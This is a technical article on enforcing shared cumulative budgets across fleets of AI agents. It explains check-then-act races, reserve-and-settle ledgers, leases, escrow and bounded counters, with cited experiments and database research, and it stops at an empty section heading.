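# Fleet-wide cumulative limits for AI agents and the cost of shared enforcement state

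## Why a limit on many agents needs a shared count

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as querying a database, sending an email or calling a paid service, until a task ends. Organisations often run many copies of one agent at the same time, and some of the limits they want apply to the copies' combined totals, such as the dollars they spend in a day, the messages they send to customers or the personal records they read. A fleet-wide cumulative limit is a cap on such a total. It is harder to enforce than a rule about single actions because the total depends on what every other copy has done.

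Suppose a company runs 30 copies of a customer-support agent and allows them a shared 100 dollars a day for paid services. Each copy is an *agent instance*, with its own context (the text the model works from) and its own stream of actions. The *fleet* is all the instances whose actions count towards the 100 dollars. A *run* is one task from the first model call to the last, including every subagent that the task starts, so an instance that answers forty tickets in a day makes forty runs. The 100 dollars are a *cumulative limit*, a cap on a total over a period. A cap on each action does not enforce that total. If a call costs 50 cents and each instance makes seven calls, each instance has spent only 3.50 dollars, but the fleet has spent 105. A *rate limit* caps how much may happen per unit of time and frees capacity again as time passes. It can also let the fleet exceed the total, since five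 dollars an hour comes to 120 dollars over the day.

An *enforcement point* is the code that allows or refuses an action before it happens. It may run inside each agent's process or in a proxy that the calls pass through. To apply the limit, it needs the day's total so far, and usually also the amounts reserved for actions that have started but not finished. When several enforcement points must use the same figures, those figures are *shared enforcement state*. The *overshoot* is the amount by which the fleet's true total exceeds the limit.

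Writing the budget into the agents' instructions is no substitute for a shared count. A contributor to *Multi-agent crews and runaway spend*, a discussion among users of the agent framework CrewAI, explains that each model works only on its own task and its input doesn't include the group's total spending, so no wording of the prompt can make it keep to the limit.

### The check-then-act race

A fleet can exceed its limit even when every instance checks a shared total before every action. Suppose the total is $99.00 and two instances, A and B, are each about to make a call that costs $0.50.

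1. A reads the total, 99.00. A moment later B reads it as well, and it is still 99.00.
2. Each adds its own 0.50, gets 99.50, finds this within 100 and makes the call. The fleet has now spent 100.00.
3. A writes its result, 99.50, back to the record. B then writes 99.50 over it. The record is now 0.50 too low.
4. Both repeat. Each reads 99.50, computes 100.00, finds this within the limit and makes the call. The fleet has spent 101.00, and the record stands at 100.00.

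Each check compared the recorded figure with the right limit and did the sum correctly, yet the fleet has overspent by a dollar while its records show it exactly on budget. Programmers call this a check-then-act race.

Two weaknesses produced this result. The first is the overwriting in step 3, which the database can prevent by adding 0.50 itself to whatever total it holds. The second is the gap between reading the total and changing it, which remains even with that fix. If A and B had both read an accurate total of 99.50, both would have passed and the total would have reached 100.50. If all 30 instances had done so, it would have reached 114.50.

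Peng (2026) gives an even smaller example in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*. A team has spent 9 of its 10 credits, and two agents each transfer 1 credit at the same moment from different accounts. Either transfer alone would stay within the limit, but together they bring the team's total to 11. A database that protects only the accounts would allow both, because the transfers conflict only in the team's total.

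With agents, the gap between checking the limit and updating the count can be long. The cost of a model call is often known only when the answer arrives, and if a person has to approve the action, the gap lasts at least until they do. Peng describes a manager who approves a purchase relying on money that other agents spent while the request was waiting.

### Separate counters

A simpler fault, which needs no unlucky timing, occurs when each agent keeps its own count. Microsoft reports an example from the test bench of TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agent runs. A research agent, which looped on a search tool, and a summariser, which received the findings over the network, worked on one run in separate processes. The run had a budget of 2 dollars, but each process kept its own counter in memory, starting at zero. Each agent could therefore spend 2 dollars, for a total of 4,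 and the system passed every test. The developers fixed the fault by moving the count into one record that both agents read and write, so the summariser starts with whatever the research agent has left.

Unlike the race, this fault grows with the number of counters and appears even if the agents never act at the same time. If thirty processes each enforce a 100-dollar limit on a private count, they can spend 3,000 dollars together. A poster in the CrewAI discussion reports that two processes running a loop with local counters spent 1,000 units against a budget of 500, and that two running the same loop with one shared database row stopped at 500. The poster builds a tool of this kind and published no code, but the result matches the arithmetic.

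According to their documentation, the budget controls that ship with agent software often do not cover a whole fleet. Pydantic's framework can cap the tokens, requests and cost of a single run, but Pydantic notes that this cap does not cover a daily ceiling shared by several worker processes, because each worker would treat the whole budget as its own. In Docker's agent runtime, an agent and the subagents it delegates to share one budget, but unrelated sessions each have their own. The counters are kept in memory, so restarting the server resets them. These controls limit each conversation separately, so a company with 30 open at once still has no limit on their total.

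The model provider's usage figures add up the calls of every instance that uses the account, but they come too late to enforce a limit. Pydantic explains that providers aggregate usage after the fact, for billing, and that customers read it by polling.

### A catalogue of reported overruns

It is hard to say how often such faults cause losses in practice. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from 21 open-source agent projects, dating from 2023 to April 2026. Khan began with GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars and kept those that offered a budget option or had an issue whose title mentioned overspending. Khan then searched their issue trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", which gave 167 candidates, and kept 110. In 63 of these, a user had reported an actual overrun. Most of the other 47 are requests for a budget control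 or admissions by maintainers that one is missing or broken.

In the most expensive case, one user reported about 2,150 dollars in unintended spending. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent 235 dollars in four days because of a loop in compaction, the step that shortens a long conversation so that it still fits the model. In Mastra, a framework for building agents, a component that observes the agent's work passed up to two million tokens to a model in one call. Neither of the last two cases requires a second agent, and a working cap on one run would have contained both. Much of the catalogue is similar, so it supports budget limits in general more than shared counts in particular.

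Khan classes 11 of the full 110 rows as delegation races, which bear directly on fleets. In these, a parent agent starts several subagents at once under one budget. Each subagent checks the budget, waits for the model's reply, and records the cost only after the reply arrives. While one subagent waits, the program runs its siblings, which read the same budget figure because none of them has deducted anything yet. This can happen within a single process on one machine, and the same paper reproduces it in a controlled experiment.

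These numbers depend on how raters classified the rows. A second rater, who had not seen the first ratings, relabelled the rows as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' admissions or feature requests. The two raters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the mechanism behind each case, chosen from eight options including delegation, kappa was only 0.44, and Khan calls that classification exploratory. The paper's discussion of its limits contradicts itself here, because it reports this second rating of the mechanisms and then states that nobody made one. The figure of 11 is therefore uncertain. The figure of 63 is somewhat uncertain too, since it comes from a separate editorial grouping and not from the four labels that the second rater scored.

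The catalogue shows that the same kind of failure recurs in projects written by different people. It cannot show how common the failure is, and Khan does not claim that it does. It includes projects partly because they had reports of overspending, leaves out closed products such as Cursor, and does not count the agents that ran without trouble. Khan also examined 20 projects chosen by popularity, without the budget filter, and found candidate cases in 12 of them. One coder did that check, judging most of the cases from an issue's title and first comment.

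### Why a rule about single requests is not enough

Many organisations already run a policy engine, a program that applies written rules to each proposed action and returns "allow" or "deny". Adding the fleet's limit as another rule is not enough if the engine judges each request alone, because it can then use only what the request contains. Under a 100-dollar daily limit, the engine should allow the 200th fifty-cent call of the day and refuse the 201st. But the two requests may be identical in every field, and then the engine must give both the same answer.

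The usual fix is to look up the total beforehand and attach it to the request. This makes it possible to write the rule, but does not remove the race condition. The *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) points out that with Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used policy engine, the caller has to keep and increment the counter, and nothing makes the decision and the increment a single step.

In one of Peng's tests, 256 transfers competed for a team budget that had room for 50. When the policy engine Cedar was given the total as part of each request, an average of about 81 transfers went through. Designs that protected the total from the check until the transfer was complete let through exactly 50. The workload was artificial because every transfer drew on the same budget. The fault lay in how the engine was connected to the database, not in Cedar's rules.

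A second test by Peng, which simulated a purchasing process without a language model, covered both arrangements in one product, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit's built-in cost counter checks and charges in one step, and the daily cost limit held in all five trials. The toolkit checked purchases against team budgets and stock before the database recorded them, and every trial ended with violations of one team's budget and one item's stock.

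An engine that records past steps still can't enforce a fleet-wide limit if it only keeps a separate record for each task. The design in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) keeps a short summary of each task's past steps, including how many there have been and whether anyone has given approval, and checks it before each new step. This is enough for a rule about the order of steps within a task. But thirty tasks have thirty summaries, and none of them contains the fleet's total.

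### Why the instances must communicate

No rule that each instance applies by itself, however ingenious, can take the place of a shared count. Let *B* be the limit, and suppose that the instances receive no information about one another during the day. Let *m*ᵢ be the most that instance *i* will spend if its work calls for as much as possible. Since the instance hears nothing, it cannot tell a day on which the others are idle from a day on which they are all busy, and so *m*ᵢ must be the same on both. On the busy day the fleet spends

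*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*₃₀,

and a guaranteed limit requires this sum to be at most *B*. On the idle day, if any one instance is to have the use of the whole budget, every *m*ᵢ must equal *B*. The sum is then 30*B*, or 3,000 dollars. Two instances are enough for the contradiction, and the TokenOps bug is exactly that case, with 2 dollars allowed to each process and 4 dollars possible in total.

Equal shares keep the fleet within its limit, but an instance with a heavy day stops at 3.33 dollars even when more than 96 dollars lie unused elsewhere. Taking turns does not help, because an instance whose turn comes in the afternoon cannot know how much was left unspent in the morning. If instances decide by independent coin tosses, an overshoot is still possible, though no longer certain. An instance could infer from silence that the others were idle if every instance had to announce its spending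 and no message were ever lost or late. But this is a form of communication, and it becomes unreliable once messages can go missing.

The remaining choice is when instances communicate. They can do so before every action by consulting a *ledger*, a single authoritative record of what the fleet has used and reserved. The total can then be exact, but each action must wait for an exchange of messages, and the fleet depends on being able to reach the ledger.

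A system can divide the limit beforehand, giving each instance, machine or region a part to use without asking again. This part is called a *lease*, and it usually expires after a set time. Lost communication is then harmless, though some of the budget will sit unused where nobody needs it. Peng points to escrow, an older database technique that reserves or allocates portions of a shared quantity so that transactions can run at the same time without breaking the overall limit.

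Each instance can also act on a local count and correct it later, when reports from the other instances arrive. TokenOps still works this way by default after its repair, reading a local copy of the count before each call. This keeps the check fast, but the fleet can exceed its limit by whatever usage the local counts don't yet include.

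## One authoritative ledger: reserve before acting

On the strict view, a limit that a fleet can exceed is only a warning, so every action must first reserve its amount in the ledger. Mavashev, in *Your AI Agent Budget Check Has a Race Condition*, argues that a budget limit matters only if it can stop the next step and that "everything else is reporting." Mavashev builds an open-source budget service and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on the product.

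Some limits exist to prevent harm that can't be corrected afterward. A company cannot unsend a message or make a leaked customer record private again, and it still owes the money for a finished model call. A soft limit also leaves its owner unsure of the worst case. If a fleet can overshoot a limit of 100 dollars, its largest possible bill depends on how many instances are running, what each call costs and how late the counts arrive, all of which can change while the limit stays the same. With a strict ledger, the largest possible bill is 100 dollars, however many instances the company adds.

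### Reserve, act and settle

The ledger keeps the limit and two running totals: *used*, the amount consumed by finished actions, and *reserved*, the amount set aside for actions still under way. A *reservation*, or hold, is the amount an agent sets aside before it acts. *Settlement* replaces the hold with the amount the action actually used and releases the rest.

```
reserve(key, estimate):          # one atomic step
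    if key already has a hold: return that hold
    if used + reserved + estimate > limit: return REFUSED
    reserved = reserved + estimate
    record a hold of this amount under key

settle(key, actual):             # one atomic step
    if this hold is already settled: return
    reserved = reserved - hold.amount
    used = used + actual
    mark the hold as settled
```

The agent estimates the most its action could cost, calls `reserve`, and acts only if it gets a hold. Afterwards it calls `settle` with the actual cost. "Atomic" means that no other request can read or change the figures partway through the block.

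Suppose again that 99.50 dollars have been used and instances A and B each want to make a 50-cent call. A's request arrives first. The ledger computes 99.50 + 0 + 0.50 = 100.00 and grants the hold. For B it computes 99.50 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 100.50 and refuses, although A has not yet spent its 50 cents.

*Used* stays within the limit because *used* + *reserved* never exceeds it and *reserved* is never negative. `reserve` raises this sum only when the result still fits within the limit. `settle` changes it by the actual usage minus the estimate, which is zero or negative if the estimate was the maximum. The guarantee holds for any number of agents, however their actions overlap, provided that actual usage never exceeds the estimate and every action goes through the ledger.

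The same procedure covers slow actions, such as the purchase in Peng's example that waits for a manager's approval. If the agent reserves the money before asking for approval, no agent can spend it on anything else, but it goes unused until the manager answers.

Financial software has long worked this way, and a fleet's ledger can use the same method. TigerBeetle's *Two-Phase Transfers* describes how a database for financial accounts reserves funds. A *pending transfer* reserves an amount, and a second step completes or cancels the transfer. The second step can never break the account's balance limit, and it can happen only once for each pending transfer.

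### Retries

The ledger may grant a hold, but its response may get lost. The agent then doesn't know whether it holds 50 cents, and if it asks again it may end up holding a dollar. An *idempotency key* prevents this. The caller attaches this identifier to a request so that the ledger can recognise a repeat and return the first result. Mavashev uses the identifier of the current step in the run as the key.

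Mavashev adds that a retry can reuse the key. That is right when the agent repeats its request to the ledger, but repeating the action requires a new key and a new hold. If a model call times out and the agent makes it again under the old key, the provider may bill both calls, in which case the ledger has reserved only 50 cents for a dollar of spending.

Even when retrying a request to the ledger, the caller has to know why it is retrying, because the reason determines which identifier to use. According to TigerBeetle's *create transfers*, an application should reuse the old identifier if it missed the last response or is correcting a malformed request, but it must generate a new one to retry after a temporary error.

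### Crashes and outcomes nobody can confirm

An agent can crash after reserving money but before settling. If its hold never expires, the rest of the fleet cannot use that money. TigerBeetle lets the application set a timeout, after which the full reserved amount returns to the account.

Releasing a reservation after a timeout works well if the agent crashed before it acted. If it crashed after the provider had done the work, the ledger releases money the company already owes, and the fleet can later overspend by that amount. A short timeout can cause the same error without a crash, because another agent may reserve the money while a slow call is still running.

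Mavashev's sample code has a similar fault. It releases the hold after any error, including a timeout or a failure in the step that records the cost. If the provider bills 20 such calls at 50 cents each, the ledger understates the day's spending by 10 dollars, and the fleet can spend 110 dollars against a limit of 100.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, sets a stricter rule. Agent libOS is a runtime, a layer of software that runs agents and carries out their requests to outside services. Before it contacts a service, it writes down what it intends to do and the reservation for it, in one database transaction. It then checks again that the action is still permitted, sends the request, classifies the outcome and settles. After a crash, the runtime's treatment of the action depends on how far it got:

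- If the database holds no record of the intention, the action never started.
- If the record exists and the runtime can establish that it never sent the request, it abandons the action and releases the hold.
- If it may have sent the request, the outcome stays "unknown". Unless a better measurement is available, the runtime charges the whole reservation.

Zhang does not treat a missing reply, a timeout or a dead process as evidence that nothing happened, because the service may just as well have done the work and failed to report it. The runtime can resolve an unknown outcome only if the service offers a way to check, such as a receipt it can look up. The runtime never repeats the action blindly to find out.

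Charging the maximum can make the ledger overstate what the fleet has spent, which at worst stops the fleet early. It is the better rule for a strict limit because releasing the hold can let the fleet exceed the limit. A company can reduce the overstatement by comparing its ledger with the provider's bill and correcting the entries. The counters in Agent libOS are not a substitute for that bill. They cover quantities such as calls, tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and computing time, and the runtime counts a call and its automatic retries as one call.

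### Several limits at once

A company usually wants more than one limit. It might allow the support fleet 2 dollars per run, 5 dollars a day per instance and 100 dollars a day in total. Each action must fit within all three limits, and the ledger must place a hold against all of them or none.

Suppose a call may cost 50 cents, and the run has already used 1.20 dollars, the instance 4.70 and the fleet 62. The call would bring the run to 1.70 and the fleet to 62.50, both within their limits, but it would bring the instance to 5.20, which is over its limit. The ledger must refuse the call and leave all three counters unchanged. If it raised the run and fleet counters before checking the instance and then refused the call, those two counters would include 50 cents for an action that never took place.

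Zhang explains that Agent libOS counts each charge against the process that acts and every process above it, up to the one that started the task. A run therefore cannot exceed its limit by starting more subagents. Limits can also overlap without nesting. The example in *Spend*, Pydantic's guide to its budget tool, combines limits of $5 per run, $100 per day and $2,000 per month with a limit of $10 per day for each customer. The tool refuses a request if any of these limits is exhausted.

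Changing several counters in one step is easiest when they are stored together. Pydantic therefore assigns all the counters of one store to the same part of a database cluster, so the cluster cannot spread them over several machines.

### Checking past spending without reserving

Pydantic's tool keeps a shared count but makes no reservations. Before a request, it reads the totals and refuses the request if a budget is already spent. After the response, it calculates the price and adds it to the totals. A fleet can keep the totals in Redis, an in-memory database that several processes can share.

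A single Redis script checks for a marker showing that it has already counted this response. If there is none, it adds the cost to every applicable budget and writes the marker. Redis runs the script atomically, so no process can see the day's total with the cost included and the month's total without it. The tool stores amounts as whole billionths of a dollar because an agent tends to repeat nearly identical requests. With coarser units, the same fraction would round the same way every time and the errors would add up. The markers last an hour by default. If a recovering process presents a response again after its marker expires, the script counts it twice, so the tool stops the fleet early rather than late.

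The script records spending atomically, but the budget check is not part of the same atomic step. A check-then-act race is therefore still possible, in which several runs pass the check before any of them records its cost. The request that exceeds the cap also still completes, so Pydantic promises only that no request starts after a budget is exhausted, not that spending stays under the cap. Pydantic calls the tool a brake on runaway loops and recommends using the provider's own figures for accounting. Its function for checking the budget before a long task doesn't reserve any of the budget either.

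Such a gate needs no estimate, never holds money idle and never rejects a call that would have fit within the limit. With one agent making one call at a time, it can exceed the limit by only part of the last call's cost.

Khan measured this with a single agent in a retry loop under a limit of 2 cents. Two tools that added up spending after each call, one of them the budget feature of the LiteLLM proxy, exceeded the limit in all 30 trials. Khan's own library, which reserves first, never exceeded it. The trials were nearly identical because Khan set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. The library also stayed within the limit in all 160 runs of a separate set at several temperatures, which is better evidence for it.

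### Three subagents under one budget

A second experiment by Khan reproduces the delegation race from the catalogue. In each trial, three subagents run at the same time under one parent's budget, and each tries to make one call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Amounts here are in thousandths of a cent. The estimated cost of each call is 31, and the true cost is 23 except in the last design. Khan ran 30 trials of each design.

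| Design | Limit | Calls allowed, of 3 | Mean spending | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Python counter, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared Python counter, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, three separate shares of 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, three separate shares of 33 | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared Rust counter, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

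In the unlocked design, each subagent checks whether its estimate fits the budget, waits for the model and then records the cost. While the first waits, the other two check their estimates against the same unspent budget, so all three pass and together they spend 69.

The locked Python version follows the ledger procedure, using a lock so that only one subagent at a time can check and reserve. The first reserves 31, and the others are refused because a second 31 would bring the total to 62, which is over the limit. The last design does the same in Rust. The two designs with separate shares divide the limit beforehand, using a budget type that the Rust compiler prevents subagents from copying. Shares of 20 are too small for an estimate of 31, so no subagent acts, while shares of 33 are large enough for all three to act.

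Some zeros in the table are less informative than others. Three calls at 23 could not have exceeded a limit of 100 under any design. The shared Rust counter ran with a shorter prompt that cost 1 per call, so three calls would have cost only 3 against a limit of 60. Khan concedes the difference in prompts, but the run still shows that the lock admitted one subagent instead of three. The clearest comparison is between the two Python versions, which had the same limit and prompt.

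That comparison shows that an unlocked counter fails when agents' calls overlap near a limit, and that a lock with a reservation is enough to prevent the failure. When Khan varied the limit, the unlocked version overshot exactly when three calls cost more than the limit allowed. But the code forces the calls to overlap, and with the temperature at zero every trial runs almost identically, so 30 trials amount to little more than one observation. The 30 out of 30 result therefore doesn't measure how often a company's own agents will overlap near a limit.

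The locked version also shows that a reservation can block a call the budget could cover. Two calls would have cost 46 in total, within the budget of 60, but only one ran. If the second subagent had waited for the first to settle, the ledger would have added its reservation of 31 to the 23 already spent and let it proceed, since the total would have been 54.

### When nobody knows the cost in advance

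The main practical objection to reserving is that it is often impossible to know in advance how much of a limit an action will use. For some limits the hold can be exact or close to it, since one message counts as one message and a query capped at 50 records cannot read more. Money is harder because providers charge by the token, and nobody knows how long the model's answer will be.

An agent can still bound the cost, because it already has the input and can set a maximum length for the output. Khan's default estimator works from the size of the request in bytes, applies a safety margin of two and assumes an answer of the maximum length. By Khan's summary, it reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. An adaptive estimator reserved a median of 2.11 times the actual cost. The default estimator's median over 5,190 calls was 2.51, so the improvement for a typical call is modest, although the default's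 mean was 6.20.

Counting the tokens directly before each call brought the ratio to about 1.0 but added 939 to 1,749 milliseconds per call. The length of the answer is still unknown at that point. A hold that covers the longest permitted answer can match the true cost only if the answer is close to that length, so the 1.0 ratio may not apply to agents whose answers vary in length.

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running models, uses reservations for its own quotas, which count tokens per minute and per day rather than dollars. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* gives an example with 4,000 countable input tokens and a 1,000-token answer. If the caller permits an answer of up to 32,000 tokens, Bedrock first deducts 36,000 from the quota. It later corrects this to 9,000, because each output token counts five times for this model. The initial deduction is even larger if the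 caller sets no maximum, because AWS warns that the value then defaults to the longest answer the model can give, for example 64,000 tokens.

The guide's second example lowers the maximum answer length to 1,250 tokens. Bedrock then deducts 5,250 at the start, but the final figure is still 9,000. AWS describes the first deduction as slightly higher than the last, but it is 3,750 lower. The hold is not an upper bound because it counts each output token once, while the settlement counts it five times. A safe hold would be 4,000 + 5 × 1,250 = 10,250. A quota that refills every minute can absorb the difference, but a ledger with the same mismatch in dollars would no longer guarantee its limit.

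A system can limit a call to fit the budget instead of estimating how many tokens it will use. *Concordat* (2026) limits the next answer to the number of tokens that remain, so the answer may break off early. This method also needs a separate allowance for each agent, which *Concordat* provides by splitting budgets. If 30 agents each limited their answers to the same shared remainder, they could use 30 times that amount in total. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, the service at a second Bedrock endpoint stops an answer midway when the output quota runs out.

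Reasoning models can break the bound because their true cost can exceed the hold. They produce hidden tokens while working towards an answer, and the provider bills for them. Khan puts these at 5 to 50 times the visible text and reports that the limit on output length does not cover them. The bound still applies where a provider's limit does include hidden tokens. Khan recommends limiting reasoning through the separate settings that some providers offer, with the ledger as a second line of defence. At 15 dollars per million tokens, a cap of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents to the hold.

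Even when the hold is large enough, a session can exceed its limit after settlement, because the ledger releases whatever the provider reports as unused. Khan simulated the effect of under-reported usage, with 1,000 sessions for each case. With truthful reports, no session exceeded its limit. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 sessions exceeded it, by 13.9 percent on average. When it reported a fifth, all of them exceeded it, by 138 percent. In a matching run of this last case, checking the ledger against the true bill after every three calls reduced the overruns to 593 sessions and 22.9 percent. A company that distrusts the reports can also release none of the hold, which preserves the limit but wastes the unused part.

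### How holds strand budget

Budget is *stranded* when an agent holds it unnecessarily while another agent needs it and can't get it. Suppose the 30 support agents share 100 dollars a day and each call actually costs 50 cents. The table shows what happens if each hold is equal to the actual cost, 2.11 times that cost, or 5 times that cost.

| Hold relative to true cost | Hold per call | Total held by 30 calls at once | Calls that can run at once after 80 dollars of spending |
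|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $15.00 | 30 |
| 2.11 | $1.055 | $31.65 | 18 |
| 5 | $2.50 | $75.00 | 8 |

With fivefold holds, thirty simultaneous calls need 75 dollars of free budget, so the ledger must reject some of them once the fleet has spent more than 25 dollars. When the fleet has spent 80 dollars, holds for eight calls take up the remaining 20, and the ledger rejects the other 22 calls even though all thirty would cost only 15 dollars.

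Most of this stranding is temporary, since the unused part of each hold returns at settlement. The ledger can therefore give two kinds of refusal. If the call would fit once current holds settle, the agent should wait and ask again. If *used* plus the estimate already exceeds the limit, waiting won't help. But some money stays stranded. With 2.50-dollar holds, the ledger refuses every call once spending passes 97.50 dollars. And if three agents crash mid-call, charging the maximum records 7.50 dollars for calls that cost 1.50 at most.

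The unspendable remainder matters most when the budget is small compared with one hold. Khan connected the library to Rig, a framework for building agents in Rust, and gave one agent 40 tasks and a limit of 5 cents. It had completed 22 tasks and spent 4.04 cents when the ledger refused the remaining tasks. The average call cost about 0.18 cents, and the holds were 5.64 times the actual cost, or about one cent each. Another hold would have taken the total just past 5 cents, so almost a fifth of the budget went unused.

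In a second run, four subagents shared the same 5-cent limit, and their total again stayed within it, at 4.00 cents. The ledger served them in order of arrival, and they completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. A shared ledger can enforce the total exactly and still let one agent use most of the budget, unless the company adds a rule for dividing it.

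## Allowances handed out in advance

A shared ledger makes every agent wait for a reply before it acts, and it lets one agent use up the limit before the others have begun. A company can avoid both problems by dividing the limit beforehand. For example, if it allows its agents 10,000 customer messages a day, it can give each of five regions 2,000. Each region then checks only its own count, in its own data centre. The total cannot pass 10,000 because no region can exceed its 2,000.

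This guarantee is as strict as the ledger's, and it holds even when the regions lose contact. The drawback, as with equal shares among the 30 support agents, is that a busy region must stop at 2,000 even if the others send nothing. Research on this method goes back to the 1980s, and most of it is about making the shares flexible without weakening the guarantee.

### The allocation invariant

The parts need not stay fixed. A ledger can hand out leases during the day, and the holders can return them or pass them on, provided that one equation stays true. Let *L* be the limit and *P* the amount the ledger has not yet handed out. For each holder *i*, let *r*ᵢ be what remains of its lease and *s*ᵢ what it has spent. Then

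*P* + (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ) + (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) = *L*,

and no term is negative. At the start of the day *P* equals *L* and everything else is zero. Four operations change the terms:

- **Grant.** If *P* is at least *g*, the ledger moves *g* from *P* to *r*ᵢ.
- **Spend.** If *r*ᵢ is at least *c*, holder *i* moves *c* from *r*ᵢ to *s*ᵢ and acts.
- **Transfer.** If *r*ᵢ is at least *t*, holder *i* moves *t* from *r*ᵢ to *r*ⱼ.
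- **Return.** Holder *i* moves an unspent amount from *r*ᵢ back to *P*.

Each operation takes an amount from one term and adds it to another, so the sum remains *L*. Because the checks also keep every term at zero or above, total spending cannot exceed *L*. Spending is by far the most frequent of the four operations, and it needs no messages because its check uses only the holder's own figures.

Grants, transfers and returns do need messages. The sender must subtract the amount before sending the message, and the receiver must add it only when the message arrives. Until then the amount belongs to neither, so the equation needs another term for amounts in transit. If the network loses the message, the amount stays in transit permanently and the fleet has a little less to spend. If the sender instead waited for the receiver's confirmation before subtracting the amount, both could spend it in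 the meantime. The receiver must also count each message only once, which the idempotency keys described for the ledger can ensure.

A holder that can't predict how much of its lease an action will use can reserve an amount from the lease before acting and settle the actual amount afterward. If many instances in a region share one lease, they need an atomic local count to prevent a check-then-act race within the region.

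### Escrow

*The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) contains a clear early statement of the idea of setting part of a quantity aside. The paper addresses database transactions that take a long time, such as an order that a clerk discusses with a customer by telephone. If the database locks the stock record during the call, nobody else can sell the item, but without a lock the stock may be gone by the time the customer agrees.

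O'Neil's method locks only the quantity in question. A program makes an ESCROW request for an amount and specifies a condition that the remaining quantity must satisfy. If the request succeeds, the program draws on the amount with USE calls. The database returns the unused portion if the transaction commits and the full amount if it aborts. A program may set aside more than it immediately needs, which makes the request close to a lease. O'Neil compares this to an advance on travel expenses.

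To decide on a request, the database keeps three figures for the quantity: the lowest value it could have once all open transactions have ended, the highest, and the value if all of them commit. If a stock holds 100 units and one transaction sets aside 50, the lowest value is 50 and the highest is still 100. Suppose a second transaction then asks for 50 on condition that at least 20 remain. The database refuses because the lowest value would fall to 0, even though the first transaction may abort and return its 50. The database would grant a request for 20 on condition that at least 30 remain. For a fleet's budget, the lowest value is the limit minus *used* minus *reserved*, which is the same figure the strict ledger checks.

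### Moving the line between two sites

O'Neil's escrow method keeps the quantity in one database. *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) describes a method for two distant sites, in which each has its own limit and a procedure for changing it. In the paper's example, two air bases have 80 aircraft each and must keep at least 100 between them. If each base agrees to keep at least 50, either can send away up to 30 without consulting the other.

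The protocol depends on the order in which the two limits change. Raising a base's minimum is always safe, but lowering it is unsafe because the two minimums might then add up to less than 100. To lower its minimum by 5, a base therefore requests that the other base first raise its own by 5, and lowers its own only after the other base confirms the change. For a usage cap, the directions reverse. If region A needs 500 more messages, region B first lowers its limit from 2,000 to 1,500 and then notifies A, which raises its limit to 2,500. Region B can refuse the request, and it cannot lower its limit below the number of messages it has already sent.

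Neither site has to lock anything at the other, and both can keep working within their current limits while a change is under way. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina prove that the constraint always holds, whether or not messages arrive. The messages carry increases and decreases, so they can arrive in any order. But applying the same increase twice would break the constraint, so if the network may duplicate messages, the system must detect the copies.

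The rules for when and how far to shift the limits are separate from the protocol. A site might request slack when it is close to its limit, or offer some when it is far from it. In one example, two bases have 61 and 57 aircraft and together need 100, which leaves a slack of 18. Splitting this evenly gives minimums of 52 and 48. The number of aircraft may change before the sites finish adjusting, so the split may no longer be even. But a poor rule can only leave slack in the wrong place, because the protocol keeps the sum of the minimums at 100 or more under any rule.

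Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina also used a model with two sites and chosen parameters to compare their protocol with two-phase commit, in which the sites lock their data and agree on each transaction before it takes effect. When all transactions stayed within the local limits, so that no limit had to move, their protocol's calculated throughput for short transactions was 563 per second, against 308 for two-phase commit. Under the same assumption, the advantage was much smaller for longer transactions with higher message overhead, at 16.6 per second against 13.3. When every short transaction first had to obtain a change of limits, their protocol's response time was still lower, at 228 milliseconds against 340.

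### Many sites and unreliable messages

Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015) extended the method to any number of sites, with no central ledger, in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*. Their *bounded counter* is a number that several data centres can each change locally but that never crosses a set bound. The distance between the number and its bound is made up of *rights*, each permitting a decrease of one. For a fleet, the counter would hold the number of messages still available, and the bound would be zero.

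Every site, or replica, keeps a copy of a table of the rights each replica has created, transferred and used. In the paper's example, a counter that must stay at 10 or above starts at 40, which gives replica 0 thirty rights. Replica 0 passes ten to each of the others. Replica 1 later increases the counter by one, which creates another right.

| Replica | Created | Sent to others | Received | Used | Rights left |
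|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The counter is now 40 + 1 − 11 = 30, which is 20 above its bound, and the replicas have 5 + 7 + 8 = 20 rights left in total.

A replica can act safely with an outdated copy of this table. Only the replica itself writes the entries for what it has created, sent and used, so its copy of those entries is always current. When it calculates its own rights, it can only be missing transfers from other replicas, so at worst it underestimates its rights and refuses an action it could have allowed.

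This table also handles duplicate messages. Its entries are running totals that never decrease, so when a replica receives another's copy, it keeps the larger of the two values for each entry. Receiving the same copy twice, or an old copy after a new one, therefore changes nothing.

A program can restrict a change to local rights or let the system seek more from other replicas if the local ones don't suffice. Most changes need no exchange with a distant data centre, which according to Balegas and colleagues can take hundreds of milliseconds. Under strong consistency, replicas put all updates into one order before accepting them. In their tests on the Riak database, this delayed all but the local clients, while the bounded counter kept its bound without that delay. A version built into the client software performed well when there was little competition for a counter but did not scale when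 many clients changed the same one. A version with a server component that grouped writes did scale. The method therefore still has to handle heavy use of a single counter within each region.

### Prepaid calls and database capacity

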